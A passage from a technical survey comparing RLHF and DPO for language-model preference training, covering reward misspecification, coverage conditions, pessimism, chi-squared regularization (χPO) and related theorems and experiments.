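| Only B–C | −2.00 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 |

DPO favours the second-best response and ends up with a lower average reward than the reference policy when A–C comparisons dominate, but it moves in the right direction when A–B comparisons dominate. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 shows that DPO moves in the wrong direction when the number of A–C comparisons exceeds the sum of twice the number of A–B comparisons and 1.65 times the number of B–C comparisons. If the other two kinds are equally common, this happens once A–C comparisons make up about 65% of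 the data.

(Training only on B–C comparisons gives a higher average reward than RLHF, but also a much larger KL divergence. Its penalised value is 2.09, compared with 2.15 for RLHF.)

The calculation involves no noisy labels or poor optimisation, so neither causes the failure. The failure is also worse than ordinary likelihood displacement, because the best response becomes less likely relative even to a response that it is usually preferred to. IPO and DPOP (a variant of DPO that penalises drops in the preferred response's probability) also moved the wrong way with the 60 comparisons, though less far. Both had an average reward of 1.97.

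RLHF with the correct reward can't reduce the average reward below that of π_ref, provided that the policy class contains π_ref. The KL penalty is zero at π_ref, so any policy with a higher penalised value than π_ref must also have a higher average reward. But this guarantee depends on a reward model that can give A, B and C separate scores. If the reward model could express only scores of the form (φ, −φ, 0), fitting the 60 comparisons would involve the same compromise as in DPO, and RLHF would produce the same policy, with an average reward of 1.90.

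In this example, giving each A–B and B–C comparison ten times the weight would restore the balanced result, but the fit would then depend heavily on ten labels. Real datasets rarely repeat a pair, so the relevant frequency is how often each kind of pair appears. The refusal data in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where most pairs contained two refusals, may have had a similar imbalance. However, it is much harder to tell which kinds of pairs need more weight in real data.

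### Why global coverage is not enough

The reference policy in this example gives every response a probability of one third, so the global coverage constant is only 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the optimal policy, whereas Song and colleagues describe it as both necessary and sufficient. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the error in the implicit reward.

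The O(C_glo √ε_r) bound of Song and colleagues also depends on ε_r, the mean squared error of the implicit reward. Global coverage does not reduce that error, and more labels can make it small only if the policy class contains π* or a policy very close to it.

In the three-response example, if we draw both responses in each pair from π_ref, the mean squared error of the reward differences is at least 1 for every θ. C_glo √ε_r is therefore at least 3 however many labels we collect, so the theorem still holds but gives no useful guarantee here.

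Song and colleagues also assume that the pairs come from π_ref. A uniform reference policy would produce the three kinds of comparison equally often, and DPO would then improve on that policy. Gopalan and colleagues make the same sampling assumption but treat the counts as fixed, so 50 of the 60 comparisons can be of one kind. Sampling from π_ref would therefore prevent the worst outcome in this example, but not the misspecification. With balanced data, DPO's average reward is still only 2.17, compared with 2.42 for RLHF with the same one-parameter policy.

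### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. For each response y in the data, the loss adds an adjustable number δ(y) to the implicit reward. Training fits these numbers together with the policy, and only the policy generates responses afterwards.

Without a constraint, the extra variables could explain every label and leave the policy nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires that

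E_π_ref[δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y)] = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. When β is large, the best policy stays close to π_ref, and adding such a δ to the reward leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged to a first approximation. The extra variables can thus absorb only those parts of the reward that RLHF would ignore anyway.

In the example, the constraint requires A and B to have the same δ. The adjusted rewards are then (βθ + δ_A, −βθ + δ_A, δ_C). Fitting the difference between A and B requires βθ = −0.5, and setting δ_A − δ_C = 1.5 then fits both comparisons with C. Since AuxDPO now fits all three differences exactly, the counts no longer affect the answer.

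Gopalan and colleagues report θ = −0.50 for AuxDPO with both the unbalanced and the balanced data, which gives an average reward of 2.20. This clearly improves on DPO but is only halfway to the exact RLHF optimum of −1.00. The shortfall comes from the large-β approximation. At β = 10, the AuxDPO and exact RLHF values of θ differ by about 5%. Many of the DPO experiments described earlier used β = 0.1, where the approximation is not guaranteed to be close.

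Gopalan and colleagues also trained three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they trained the models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each model gave the higher score to the better response in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the same model before preference training.

| Model | DPO | AuxDPO |
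|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +14.1% | +43.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −8.2% | +18.4% |

These figures measure only how a model ranks given responses, not the quality of those it generates. A more direct test measured the accuracy of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it was 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on other questions from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. However, IPO had a larger gain than AuxDPO when the 1-billion-parameter model, trained on UltraFeedback, ranked correct and incorrect MMLU-Pro answers.

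The experiments have no RLHF baseline, so they don't show whether AuxDPO moves a language model towards the RLHF solution. The theory is also difficult to apply to large models, because a nonzero δ can satisfy the constraint only if the gradients of the recorded responses are linearly dependent. A model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so δ = 0 may be the only exact solution. The implementation for large models replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and adds a term that keeps δ away from zero. Some of the gain could therefore come from another effect of the extra variables, such as giving each pair an adjustable margin.

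The results of a test of capacity fit the intended explanation better. When Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last block of a network, or a small adapter inside it, AuxDPO ranked responses significantly better than DPO. They also report that accuracy tended to rise with the share of parameters they trained, with little gain beyond 75%. However, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

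### When the reward model is the weaker one

RLHF loses its advantage if the reward model is the one that cannot represent its target. Nika and colleagues analyse this case for linear rewards. They assume that the best linear reward is within ε_app of the true reward on every response, and that the optimal policy for the penalised objective is still loglinear. The following terms are then added to their bounds on the unpenalised gap:

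- 2ε_app for RLHF,
- the smaller of 2ε_app and a multiple of β KL(π_θ*‖π*) for DPO, where π_θ* is the best loglinear policy.

We would expect the RLHF term from the earlier inequality, which adds the reward errors under the learned and optimal policies. If ε_app is 0.05, the RLHF bound includes a loss of 0.1 that no amount of data removes. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can avoid a constant loss by reducing β in proportion to 1/√n, provided the KL divergence stays bounded.

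The argument depends mostly on that proviso. If the policy class contains π*, as they assume, the KL divergence is zero and the extra DPO term vanishes at every β. If it doesn't, reducing β also changes π*, which becomes more concentrated and harder to approximate. By the identity derived at the start, β KL(π_θ*‖π*) is exactly the penalised gap of π_θ*. For the question about Australia's capital and a policy class that contains only π_ref, this term is 0.22 at β = 0.5, 0.43 at β = 0.1 and 0.49 at β = 0.01. DPO's advantage therefore depends on having a policy that can express what the reward model can't, and a small β doesn't make up for lacking one.

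The constant for RLHF may also be too optimistic because it is based on the best linear approximation, while maximum likelihood fits a misspecified reward model using the same count-weighted projection as DPO. If most comparisons involve responses with similar features, a small misfit on those pairs can cause a large error in the learned weights, and therefore errors well above ε_app on other responses.

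### Four combinations of reward model and policy

Both theorems of Nika and colleagues are upper bounds, so they don't prove that RLHF does worse. Shi and colleagues compare the policies that RLHF and DPO produce, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They call a model class strong if it contains its target and weak if it doesn't. They measure performance by the penalised value.

| Reward model | Policy | Result |
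|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | RLHF and DPO both reach π* |
| Strong | Weak | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Weak | Strong | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Weak | Weak | Equal if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

With a strong reward model and a weak policy, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in the policy class. DPO chooses from the same class, so it cannot do better.

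Their example of a strict difference uses the same one-parameter policy as Gopalan and colleagues' example, but with rewards of 1 for A and B and 0 for C. If the data contain all three kinds of comparison equally often, A–C comparisons raise θ exactly as strongly as B–C comparisons lower it, so DPO stays at the uniform policy and answers C a third of the time. At β = 0.1, RLHF does better by moving θ to about 10 or −10, which nearly eliminates C and gives a penalised value of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO. Once β reaches one third, however, the penalty keeps RLHF at the uniform policy too.

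The unbalanced data that gave DPO a poor policy in the earlier example would work well in this one. With 5 A–B, 5 B–C and 50 A–C comparisons and β = 0.1, DPO moves θ to about 5.8. The resulting policy answers C only 0.3% of the time, and its penalised value almost equals RLHF's. The best mix of pairs depends on the reward, so a designer who doesn't know the reward can't choose it in advance.

To show the opposite result, Shi and colleagues apply the restriction to the reward model and leave the policy unrestricted. The reward model must score C halfway between A and B. It gives all three the same score, so RLHF stays at the uniform policy. DPO reaches π*, which has a penalised value of 0.96 at β = 0.1.

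A weak reward model with a strong policy is realistic when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system that used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. Using a larger reward model can reduce this disadvantage for RLHF. If the two models are the same size, the policy is more likely to be the weaker one, by the soft-value argument in the previous section.

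When the reward model and the policy both have limited capacity, a better fit to the labels doesn't guarantee a better policy. In one of the paper's examples, responses A and B again have rewards of 1 and C has a reward of 0, but the reward model can represent only one reward function, which wrongly ranks A above B. DPO's implicit reward fits the preferences better by treating all three responses as equal. Yet RLHF achieves the higher penalised value, 0.73 against 0.67, because its ranking error happens to move probability away from C.

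In summary, Shi and colleagues say that better reward learning yields higher value. The example shows that better reward learning can't mean a closer fit to the recorded preferences. They show that when the policy class can express every reward the reward model can, improving the resulting policy amounts to reducing the squared error in reward differences on pairs drawn from that policy. Maximum likelihood on pairs from π_ref uses the wrong pairs for this purpose and gives little weight to errors where one response nearly always wins.

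Some of the other proven differences are too small to matter in practice. In one example, adding a more accurate reward to the reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, but only by about 0.000005 in penalised value.

Changing the pairs during training can help a policy with limited capacity. Shi and colleagues consider rewards of 24, 12 and 0 for A, B and C, with β = 1 and θ limited to between −2 and 2. With pairs from the uniform reference policy, DPO stops at a θ of about 0.76 because B–C comparisons favour a lower θ. If each new pair comes from the current policy instead, B–C comparisons become rarer as A becomes more likely. θ then rises to its limit of 2, which increases the penalised value from about 15.6 to 20.3. But when A and B both have a reward of 12, Shi and colleagues find numerically that DPO remains at the uniform policy even with a sampling scheme designed to approximate the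 RLHF objective.

### The GPT-2 experiments

Shi and colleagues tested the four combinations on GPT-2-large, the model from their sample-size experiment. They used scores from a separate harmlessness model as the true reward. For a strong reward model, they used this true reward directly in RLHF. For a weak one, they trained only the scoring layer and last block of a GPT-2-large model on a safety dataset. They trained all of the strong policy but froze the first half of the weak policy's blocks. Each experiment used 10,000 training prompts and three random seeds.

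RLHF achieved a higher reward than DPO when the reward model was strong and the policy was weak, and DPO did better when the strengths were reversed. DPO also achieved a higher reward when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being more limited than the policy. When both were strong, RLHF gained a clear advantage as they increased the scale of the reward.

These results match the predictions, but the experiments compared unusual versions of both methods. The DPO policy trained on new pairs sampled from itself, with exact preference probabilities computed from the true reward. The RLHF policy also trained on its own samples, but it minimised the squared gap between explicit and implicit reward differences instead of using PPO.

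With a strong reward model, both methods therefore had the same information about the same kind of samples, and they differed mainly in whether the loss was logistic or squared. RLHF's success with a weak policy supports the theory's claim that minimizing DPO's loss leads to the wrong compromise, even with good pairs. We can infer little from it about ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset.

The weak-reward result is harder to interpret because RLHF used a reward model trained on a fixed dataset, while DPO had access to the true reward on every new pair. DPO can't have that advantage in a project with limited human labels. The frozen layers probably hurt RLHF, but the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of DPO's extra information. A fairer test would train the weak reward model and an offline DPO policy on the same labels and vary only the number of trainable layers.

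### Preferences that no reward can fit

Wills and colleagues point out that a larger model may not remove misspecification, because the Bradley–Terry form itself limits which preferences can be represented. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, no assignment of rewards can produce these preferences, even with a separate score for every response.

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward. If they mostly compare A with B, the best fit puts A first, C in the middle and B last. If they mostly compare B with C, it puts B first. This is true of both an unrestricted reward model and an unrestricted DPO policy, so how often each pair is compared determines which response RLHF and DPO favour, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

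## Caution as a remedy: pessimism and stronger penalties

Standard RLHF and DPO don't adjust a learned reward for how many labels support it, even when there are none. This is risky because overrating a response usually does much more harm than underrating it. In the toy case with β = 0.5, scoring "Vienna" too high by 3 leaves RLHF with a penalised gap of 1.14. Scoring it too low by 3 leaves a gap of about 0.001, because the ideal policy answers "Vienna" only 0.2% of the time.

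Pessimism uses this asymmetry by giving uncertain responses low scores. If it works equally well in RLHF and DPO, much of their fragility comes from a shared lack of caution rather than from which method is used.

### Lower bounds on the reward

The simplest version assumes that each response comes with a noisy numerical reward instead of a comparison. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, score a response by its average observed reward minus

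√(4 log(2SA/δ)/N).

Here N is the number of times the response appears, S the number of prompts, A the number of possible responses and δ the accepted chance of error. With one prompt, three responses and δ = 0.05, the deduction is 0.98 after 20 observations and 0.44 after 100. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so 20 observations still give very little information about a response's reward. The policy is then the usual KL-regularized optimum, computed with the reduced scores.

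Comparisons determine only reward differences, so a lower bound on reward must be relative to a baseline. In the toy case with features, "Canberra" is (1, 1), "Sydney" is (1, 0) and "Vienna" is (0, 3). Comparisons of "Canberra" with "Sydney" leave the "Australian" weight unknown because both responses have the same value for that feature. If we know only that this weight lies between −4 and 4, the worst-case advantage over an average response from π_ref is 0.43 for "Canberra", −0.57 for "Sydney" and −1.49 for "Vienna". A policy optimised for these worst-case advantages with β = 0.5 answers "Canberra" 88% of the time, almost exactly as often as π* does.

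The baseline has to be something the data cover. If we measured every response against "Vienna", the lower bound would be −6 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Vienna", so we would choose "Vienna". The range for the unknown weight also has to contain the true value, 3. With a range of −1 to 1, "Vienna" would again have the highest lower bound.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that, with comparison data and linear rewards, a policy based on plain maximum likelihood can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, the guarantee for the plain method depends on how well the data cover every policy. The pessimistic method performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, with a gap of order √(poly(C, d)/n), where C is that policy's coverage constant, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons.

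This algorithm needs fixed, known features, so nobody can apply it directly to a whole language model. The main obstacle is estimating how uncertain a neural network's reward is for each response. Heuristic estimates exist, but the theorems don't cover them.

Caution can also discard useful generalisation. In the example from Song and colleagues where the best response never appears in the data, DPO finds it by extrapolating along a feature. A lower bound based on counts would give that response the worst possible score. Basing the bound on the right features would avoid this, but requires knowing which features are right.

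### Why the KL penalty is too weak

The KL penalty also discourages rare responses, so it might seem to do the same job. Huang and colleagues show that it grows too slowly. They measure coverage by the average probability ratio,

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

instead of the largest one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if e is the error in the learned reward,

E_π[|e|] ≤ √C(π) · √(E_π_ref[e²]).

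For the RLHF policy that answers "Vienna" 49% of the time, C(π) is about 24.5 and the root-mean-square error under π_ref is 0.3. The bound is 1.49, and the actual average error is 1.47. So C(π) measures how much a policy can amplify its reward model's errors, and this policy amplifies them almost as much as the bound allows.

KL divergence doesn't track this amplification. A policy that gives half its probability to a response with reference probability 0.01 has a KL of 1.6 and a C of 25. If the reference probability is one in a million, the KL rises only to 6.2, while C rises to 250,000.

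Suppose we subtract β C(π) from the learned reward instead. Writing ε for the root-mean-square error, the most that a policy can gain from errors after paying the penalty is

√C · ε − βC ≤ ε²/(4β),

whatever value C takes. Overoptimisation is then under control for every policy, including those the data cover badly. In return, the penalty handicaps good policies by β times their own C, so β still has to balance two errors.

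C(π) equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, in the convention that Huang and colleagues use, so this is chi-squared regularization.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turn this penalty into a direct method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO). Its loss is DPO's with a different function of the probability ratio z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x):

L_χPO(π) = −average over pairs of log σ( clip[ βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l) ] ), with φ(z) = z + log z.

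DPO uses log z alone. The clipping keeps the difference within twice the assumed range of the true reward.

The new function comes from repeating the DPO derivation with the sum of the chi-squared and KL penalties. For any penalty of the form E_π_ref[f(z)], the optimal policy satisfies r = βf′(z) plus a constant for each prompt, if no probability is zero. The mixed penalty has f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, whose derivative is z + log z. A chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where this formula does not hold, but adding the KL term prevents this.

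The mixed penalty sharply limits how far a policy can favour any response. The ratio z averages 1 under π_ref, so at least one response has z ≤ 1 and therefore φ(z) ≤ 1. If rewards span a range R, every other response has φ(z) ≤ 1 + R/β, so z ≤ 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with e^10 (about 22,000) under a KL penalty.

The next table applies both penalties to the toy case. It shows the true reward of the optimal policy when the reward model scores "Vienna" correctly at 0 and when it wrongly scores it at 3.

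| β | KL, correct score | KL, wrong score | Mixed, correct score | Mixed, wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

At the same β, the mixed penalty is more conservative, so its policy is worse when the reward model is right. But the mixed penalty at β = 0.25 beats the KL penalty at β = 0.5 whether the reward model is right or wrong, so a larger β alone doesn't explain the improvement.

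χPO doesn't remove the underdetermination in DPO's loss, but it changes the implicit reward that a bad solution requires. For a policy that answers "Vienna" 90% of the time at β = 0.5, DPO's implicit reward for "Vienna" exceeds that for "Canberra" by 3.1. Under χPO the difference is 48.

A limit on implicit rewards is therefore much more effective in χPO. If the implicit rewards of any two responses can differ by at most 2, "Vienna" can have at most 2.8% of the probability under χPO at β = 0.5, compared with 11.5% under DPO. At β = 0.1, the maximum is 10% under χPO and 99.8% under DPO.

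The main theorem assumes such a limit, V, for every pair of responses, and also that the policy class contains the optimum for the mixed penalty. The feedback consists of Bradley–Terry comparisons of responses from π_ref. For any comparison policy with coverage C, the expected reward of the χPO policy then falls short by at most the order of

V e^(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. This is an unpenalised gap with single-policy coverage. Since π_ref has C = 1, χPO also can't end up much worse than its starting point once n is large.

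The bound requires knowing C to choose β. If C is unknown, a β proportional to 1/√n still works, but the gap then grows with C instead of √C.

For a language model, the comparison policy can't be one that always gives a single ideal answer, because if π_ref produces that answer with probability 10^−40, C is 10^40. A policy that samples from the best 1% of what π_ref produces has C = 100, and restricting it to the best 0.1% requires ten times as many comparisons for the same bound. This fits Aouad and colleagues' result that the useful distance from π_ref grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

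χPO is easy to run on a language model, but its assumptions are hard to enforce. Clipping inside the loss affects only recorded pairs, so it doesn't limit the implicit reward of "Vienna". As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, enforcing V everywhere would mean checking every pair of responses.

### A case where every KL penalty does badly

Huang and colleagues also construct an example where no choice of β makes the KL penalty competitive. One response has reference probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare responses each have reference probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The learner knows that one of these two has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which. A fourth response has the remaining probability and reward 0.

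For large n, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare response. The two candidate rewards then fit equally well, and the proof assumes that the learner picks the wrong one. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, the KL-regularized optimum puts half its probability on the worthless rare response, which yields a true reward of 0.25. Always giving the safe response would yield 0.5, and that policy has a coverage constant of only 2. With the same wrong reward and β = 0.032, the optimum under the mixed penalty puts about 0.8% of its probability on the worthless response.

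A larger β protects the KL policy but keeps it close to π_ref. At β = 0.15, the loss compared with the safe response is only 0.03, so a well-tuned KL penalty does reasonably well on this first prompt. The full construction adds a second prompt with a small reward difference, which a large β prevents the policy from exploiting. No single β then makes the total loss fall faster than 1/log n. Increasing n from a thousand comparisons to a million can halve a loss of order 1/log n, while a loss of order 1/√n becomes about 32 times smaller.

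In this example, RLHF and DPO would fit the same two candidate rewards and output the same KL-regularized policy. Clipping wouldn't help RLHF, because the rewards already lie between 0 and 1.

A chi-squared penalty works for RLHF as well as DPO. In the same paper, χ²-RLHF fits an ordinary reward model to comparisons, then optimises it with a smoothed chi-squared penalty. PPO would be suitable for this second step. The guarantee for χ²-RLHF depends on C and n in the same way as χPO's, but it does not need the limit V on implicit rewards, because engineers can clip an explicit reward directly. RLHF therefore keeps a modest advantage, but most of the improvement in coverage dependence comes from changing the penalty. Huang and colleagues report no language-model experiments with χ²-RLHF.

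### The supervised loss as an adversarial regularizer

Adding a supervised loss to DPO is a common remedy for likelihood displacement. Liu and colleagues (2024) derived it from pessimism. They begin with a game in which a policy must do well against an unfavourable reward:

max over π, min over r of { α( E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ) + L(r) }.

The opponent chooses a reward that makes π look bad compared with π_ref, subject to a penalty for poor fit, L(r), which is the usual loss on the comparisons. If the data contain little information about the responses π favours, the opponent can assign them lower rewards without increasing L(r) much. The coefficient α sets how much this matters.

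Running this game on a language model would be difficult, so Liu and colleagues reverse the order and choose the reward first. The best reply to a reward r is its KL-regularized optimum π_r. Substituting the formula for π_r turns the part in parentheses into β KL(π_ref‖π_r), and the whole problem becomes

minimise L_DPO(π) + αβ KL(π_ref‖π).

Apart from a constant, KL(π_ref‖π) is the supervised loss on samples from π_ref. The same algebra works with other baselines, so using the preferred responses as the baseline gives a supervised loss on those responses.

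In the toy case, this term ranks the policies that fit the comparisons equally well. The best one answers "Vienna" exactly 1% of the time, as π_ref does, however small α is. HyPO's penalty on new samples gave 1.4% in the same case.

Reversing the order is harmless if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear classes usually satisfy this, but neural networks generally don't. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, the supervised loss fails on their example with two rare responses. The two candidate rewards have the same DPO loss and, by symmetry, the same supervised loss, so these losses don't favor either candidate. In the original game, the policy has to do well under both candidates, so the safe response is the better choice because each rare response is worthless under one of them.

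The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it uses a class of two rewards, which is very unlike a large network. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, the supervised loss prevented the fall in refusals, so it can be useful without meeting the theorem's conditions.

### Testing χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR dataset, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 93,000 training pairs. GPT-4o judged the final summaries for 512 prompts against those in the dataset. The table gives average win rates over three random seeds.

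| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings of β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates a small β and long training. At β = 0.05, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO kept improving before levelling off. According to these results, someone who tunes β and stops DPO early would gain little from switching to χPO.

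The experiments also depart from the theory. Huang and colleagues tuned two extra settings for χPO in a small search, while DPO had none. In five of the six comparisons, they appear to have replaced z in the link function with its fourth root, which gives a weaker penalty and slower guaranteed rates.

They give numerical stability as the reason, and the limit on z suggests that a penalty strong enough for the theorem may also be too strong for long responses. With rewards spanning a range of 1 and β = 0.05, the original penalty caps the ratio for an entire response at 21, so the KL can't exceed about 3. In experiments by Song and colleagues, DPO policies on the same task reached a KL of 45 to 69. Taking the fourth root raises the ratio cap to about 194,000 and the KL limit to about 12.

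### Faster rates with the KL penalty

Pessimism can also be combined with the KL penalty. In their 2025 analysis of offline data, Zhao and colleagues subtract an uncertainty bonus from the learned reward and then take the ordinary KL-regularized optimum. This method reaches a penalised gap of δ at the 1/(βδ) rate and requires the data to cover only π*.

Their earlier bound, (1/β) E[e²], takes the expectation under the optimal policy for some unknown reward between r* and r̂, so the data had to cover all such policies. Now suppose r̂ never exceeds r*. As we move from r* towards r̂, the most underrated responses lose probability, and these are the ones with the largest squared errors. The average squared error is therefore highest at π* itself, so

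J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E_π*[e²].

When the reward model underrates "Vienna" by 3, this bound is 0.043, compared with up to 8.8 for overrating it by 3.

Pessimism can't replace coverage of the optimal policy. Zhao and colleagues prove that for some problems every algorithm needs a number of observations proportional to both the largest ratio π*/π_ref and, when δ is small, 1/(βδ). With β = 0.1, the theorem covers ratios from 2 to about 12. If the data contain very few of the good responses, pessimistic training avoids very bad responses but still can't learn the good ones efficiently.

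For chi-squared and similar penalties, the same paper obtains the 1/(βδ) rate with no coverage coefficient and no pessimism. Coverage still matters, because the gap is now measured on an objective that includes the stronger penalty. The policy that maximises this objective stays close to π_ref and may have a poor true reward. In the toy case at β = 0.5, the mixed penalty gives a true reward of only 0.74 even with perfect scores. In simulations with 100 responses and 20 features, and in a task built from images of handwritten digits, worse coverage increased the gap under the KL penalty, as predicted, but had little effect under the chi-squared penalty once the sample was large enough.

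Ji and colleagues settle how the gap depends on β when responses share no features. Up to logarithms, the best possible worst-case gap is

- SAC/(βn) when β is above about √(SAC/n),
- √(SAC/n) when β is smaller.

With one prompt, three responses, C = 1.8 and 10,000 observations, the KL penalty speeds up learning when β is above 0.023 and doesn't affect the rate when β is below it. For ten-token answers, the number of possible responses, A, is about 10^51, so a language model can't learn from any realistic dataset without sharing information between responses.

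*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/δ rate to the penalty KL(π_ref‖π), again using pessimism. The supervised loss comes from the same divergence, but here the divergence replaces the usual KL penalty and the reward is already fixed. This penalty gives little protection against an overrated response, so most of the protection has to come from pessimism. With "Vienna" wrongly scored at 3 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy answers "Vienna" 79% of the time, compared with 49% under the usual penalty.

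### The price of leaving pessimism out

Several recent papers reach the fast rate without lowering any scores. They can do this because a bounded reward and a KL penalty already limit how far the learned policy can be from π*. If r* and r̂ both lie between 0 and 1, then

π̂/π* = exp((r̂ − r*)/β) · Z*/Ẑ ≤ e^(2/β),

where Z* and Ẑ are the two partition functions. Data that cover π* with constant C therefore cover π̂ with a constant of at most C e^(2/β). At β = 0.5 the extra factor is 55, and at β = 0.1 it is 4.9 × 10^8.

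This exponential appears in the published guarantees. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses comparisons and plain estimates, and Ji and colleagues list its bound as proportional to e^(1/β)/(βn). *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies tasks with H successive decisions, and its bound without pessimism contains the factor e^(H(H+1)/β). This factor is the e^(2/β) just derived when H = 1, and about 10^478 when H = 10 and β = 0.1. Adding pessimism removes the factor and keeps the fast rate.

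Chen and Zhang (2026) also rely on the KL penalty alone in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, which studies games between several learners. They present the penalty as a replacement for pessimism, which is reasonable when β is large. But their bound for m players contains e^(m/β), so with the small β that language-model projects often use, it is far too large to be a useful guarantee.

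The theorems differ in what feedback they assume and in whether anyone could run the algorithm on a language model:

| Result | Feedback | Pessimism | Use with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, usual KL | Numerical; extended to comparisons | Yes | Only with approximate uncertainty estimates |
| Zhao and colleagues, chi-squared | Numerical; extended to comparisons | No | Possible with approximate policy optimisation |
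| Ji and colleagues | Numerical | Yes | No, it needs a count for every response |
| Zhao and colleagues, reversed KL | Numerical | Yes | Only with approximate uncertainty estimates |
| *Greedy Sampling* | Comparisons | No | Possible, since it resembles ordinary RLHF |
| Hao and colleagues | Numerical | Optional | No, it stores a value for every state and action |
| Chen and Zhang | Numerical | No | Not directly, since it must solve a game for each prompt |

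These results help assess the conjecture of Song and colleagues that covering π* alone is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty. The example of Huang and colleagues doesn't quite prove it, because the well-covered policy there is the safe response, not π*. A closer example is one where both rare responses are worthless, but the reward class also contains a reward that gives one of them a score of 1. Then π* is well covered, with a largest ratio below 2. About 37% of datasets never contain that response, so they can't rule out the wrong reward. If RLHF uses that reward with n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, its penalised gap is about 0.45.

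This gap persists as n grows if β shrinks as 1/(2 log n), but disappears if β stays at 0.072, because the rare response then becomes too rare for the KL-regularized policy to favour. The conjecture therefore seems right if we want a guarantee that remains useful for small β. With a fixed β and a bounded reward, coverage of π* is enough in principle, but the data needed can grow exponentially in 1/β.

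### When no reward fits the preferences

All the guarantees with single-policy coverage assume that a reward exists. When preferences are cyclic, a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that covering such a policy is not enough to find it. They describe two problems with different true preferences, in both of which the data cover such a policy with a coverage constant of at most 2. Every algorithm has an average gap of at least 1/8 on one of the two, however many comparisons it receives.

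Identifying an unbeaten policy is difficult because it must hold up against every opponent, including those missing from the data. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) achieves a gap of order 1/n from noisy pairwise payoffs, such as human preferences, without pessimism, but it requires data that cover the unbeaten policy paired with every possible opponent. The paper also gives a version in which a policy improves by playing against itself, which would be easier to adapt to a language model than solving the game exactly.

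An iterative version of χPO needs somewhat less coverage. For each policy, the data must cover at least one challenger nearly as strong as the best. The algorithm learns a model of the preferences, then updates the policy by repeated regression. It could therefore run on a language model, although Huang and colleagues tested only basic χPO.

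## What sampling new responses adds, and what comparisons of trained models show

Pessimism makes careful use of a fixed set of comparisons. Another way to deal with poor coverage is to sample new responses from the policy during training. RLHF always does this, and some versions of DPO do too. What the new responses contribute depends on how training uses them:

- HyPO leaves them unlabelled and uses them only to estimate the KL penalty.
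- RLHF scores them with a reward model fitted to the old comparisons.
- Online DPO, in its original sense, asks an annotator to compare them, which produces new preference labels.

Only new labels add information about what people prefer. The KL penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, and a reward model's scores depend on comparisons people have already made.

### Sampling without new labels

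Raheja and Pochhi attribute RLHF's weaker coverage requirement to exploration. They argue that online methods generate their own data and can therefore find high-reward responses that the dataset doesn't cover. This is a common explanation, but the guarantee in Song and colleagues' theorem comes from keeping the policy near π_ref, so RLHF never finds a good response that has zero probability under π_ref.

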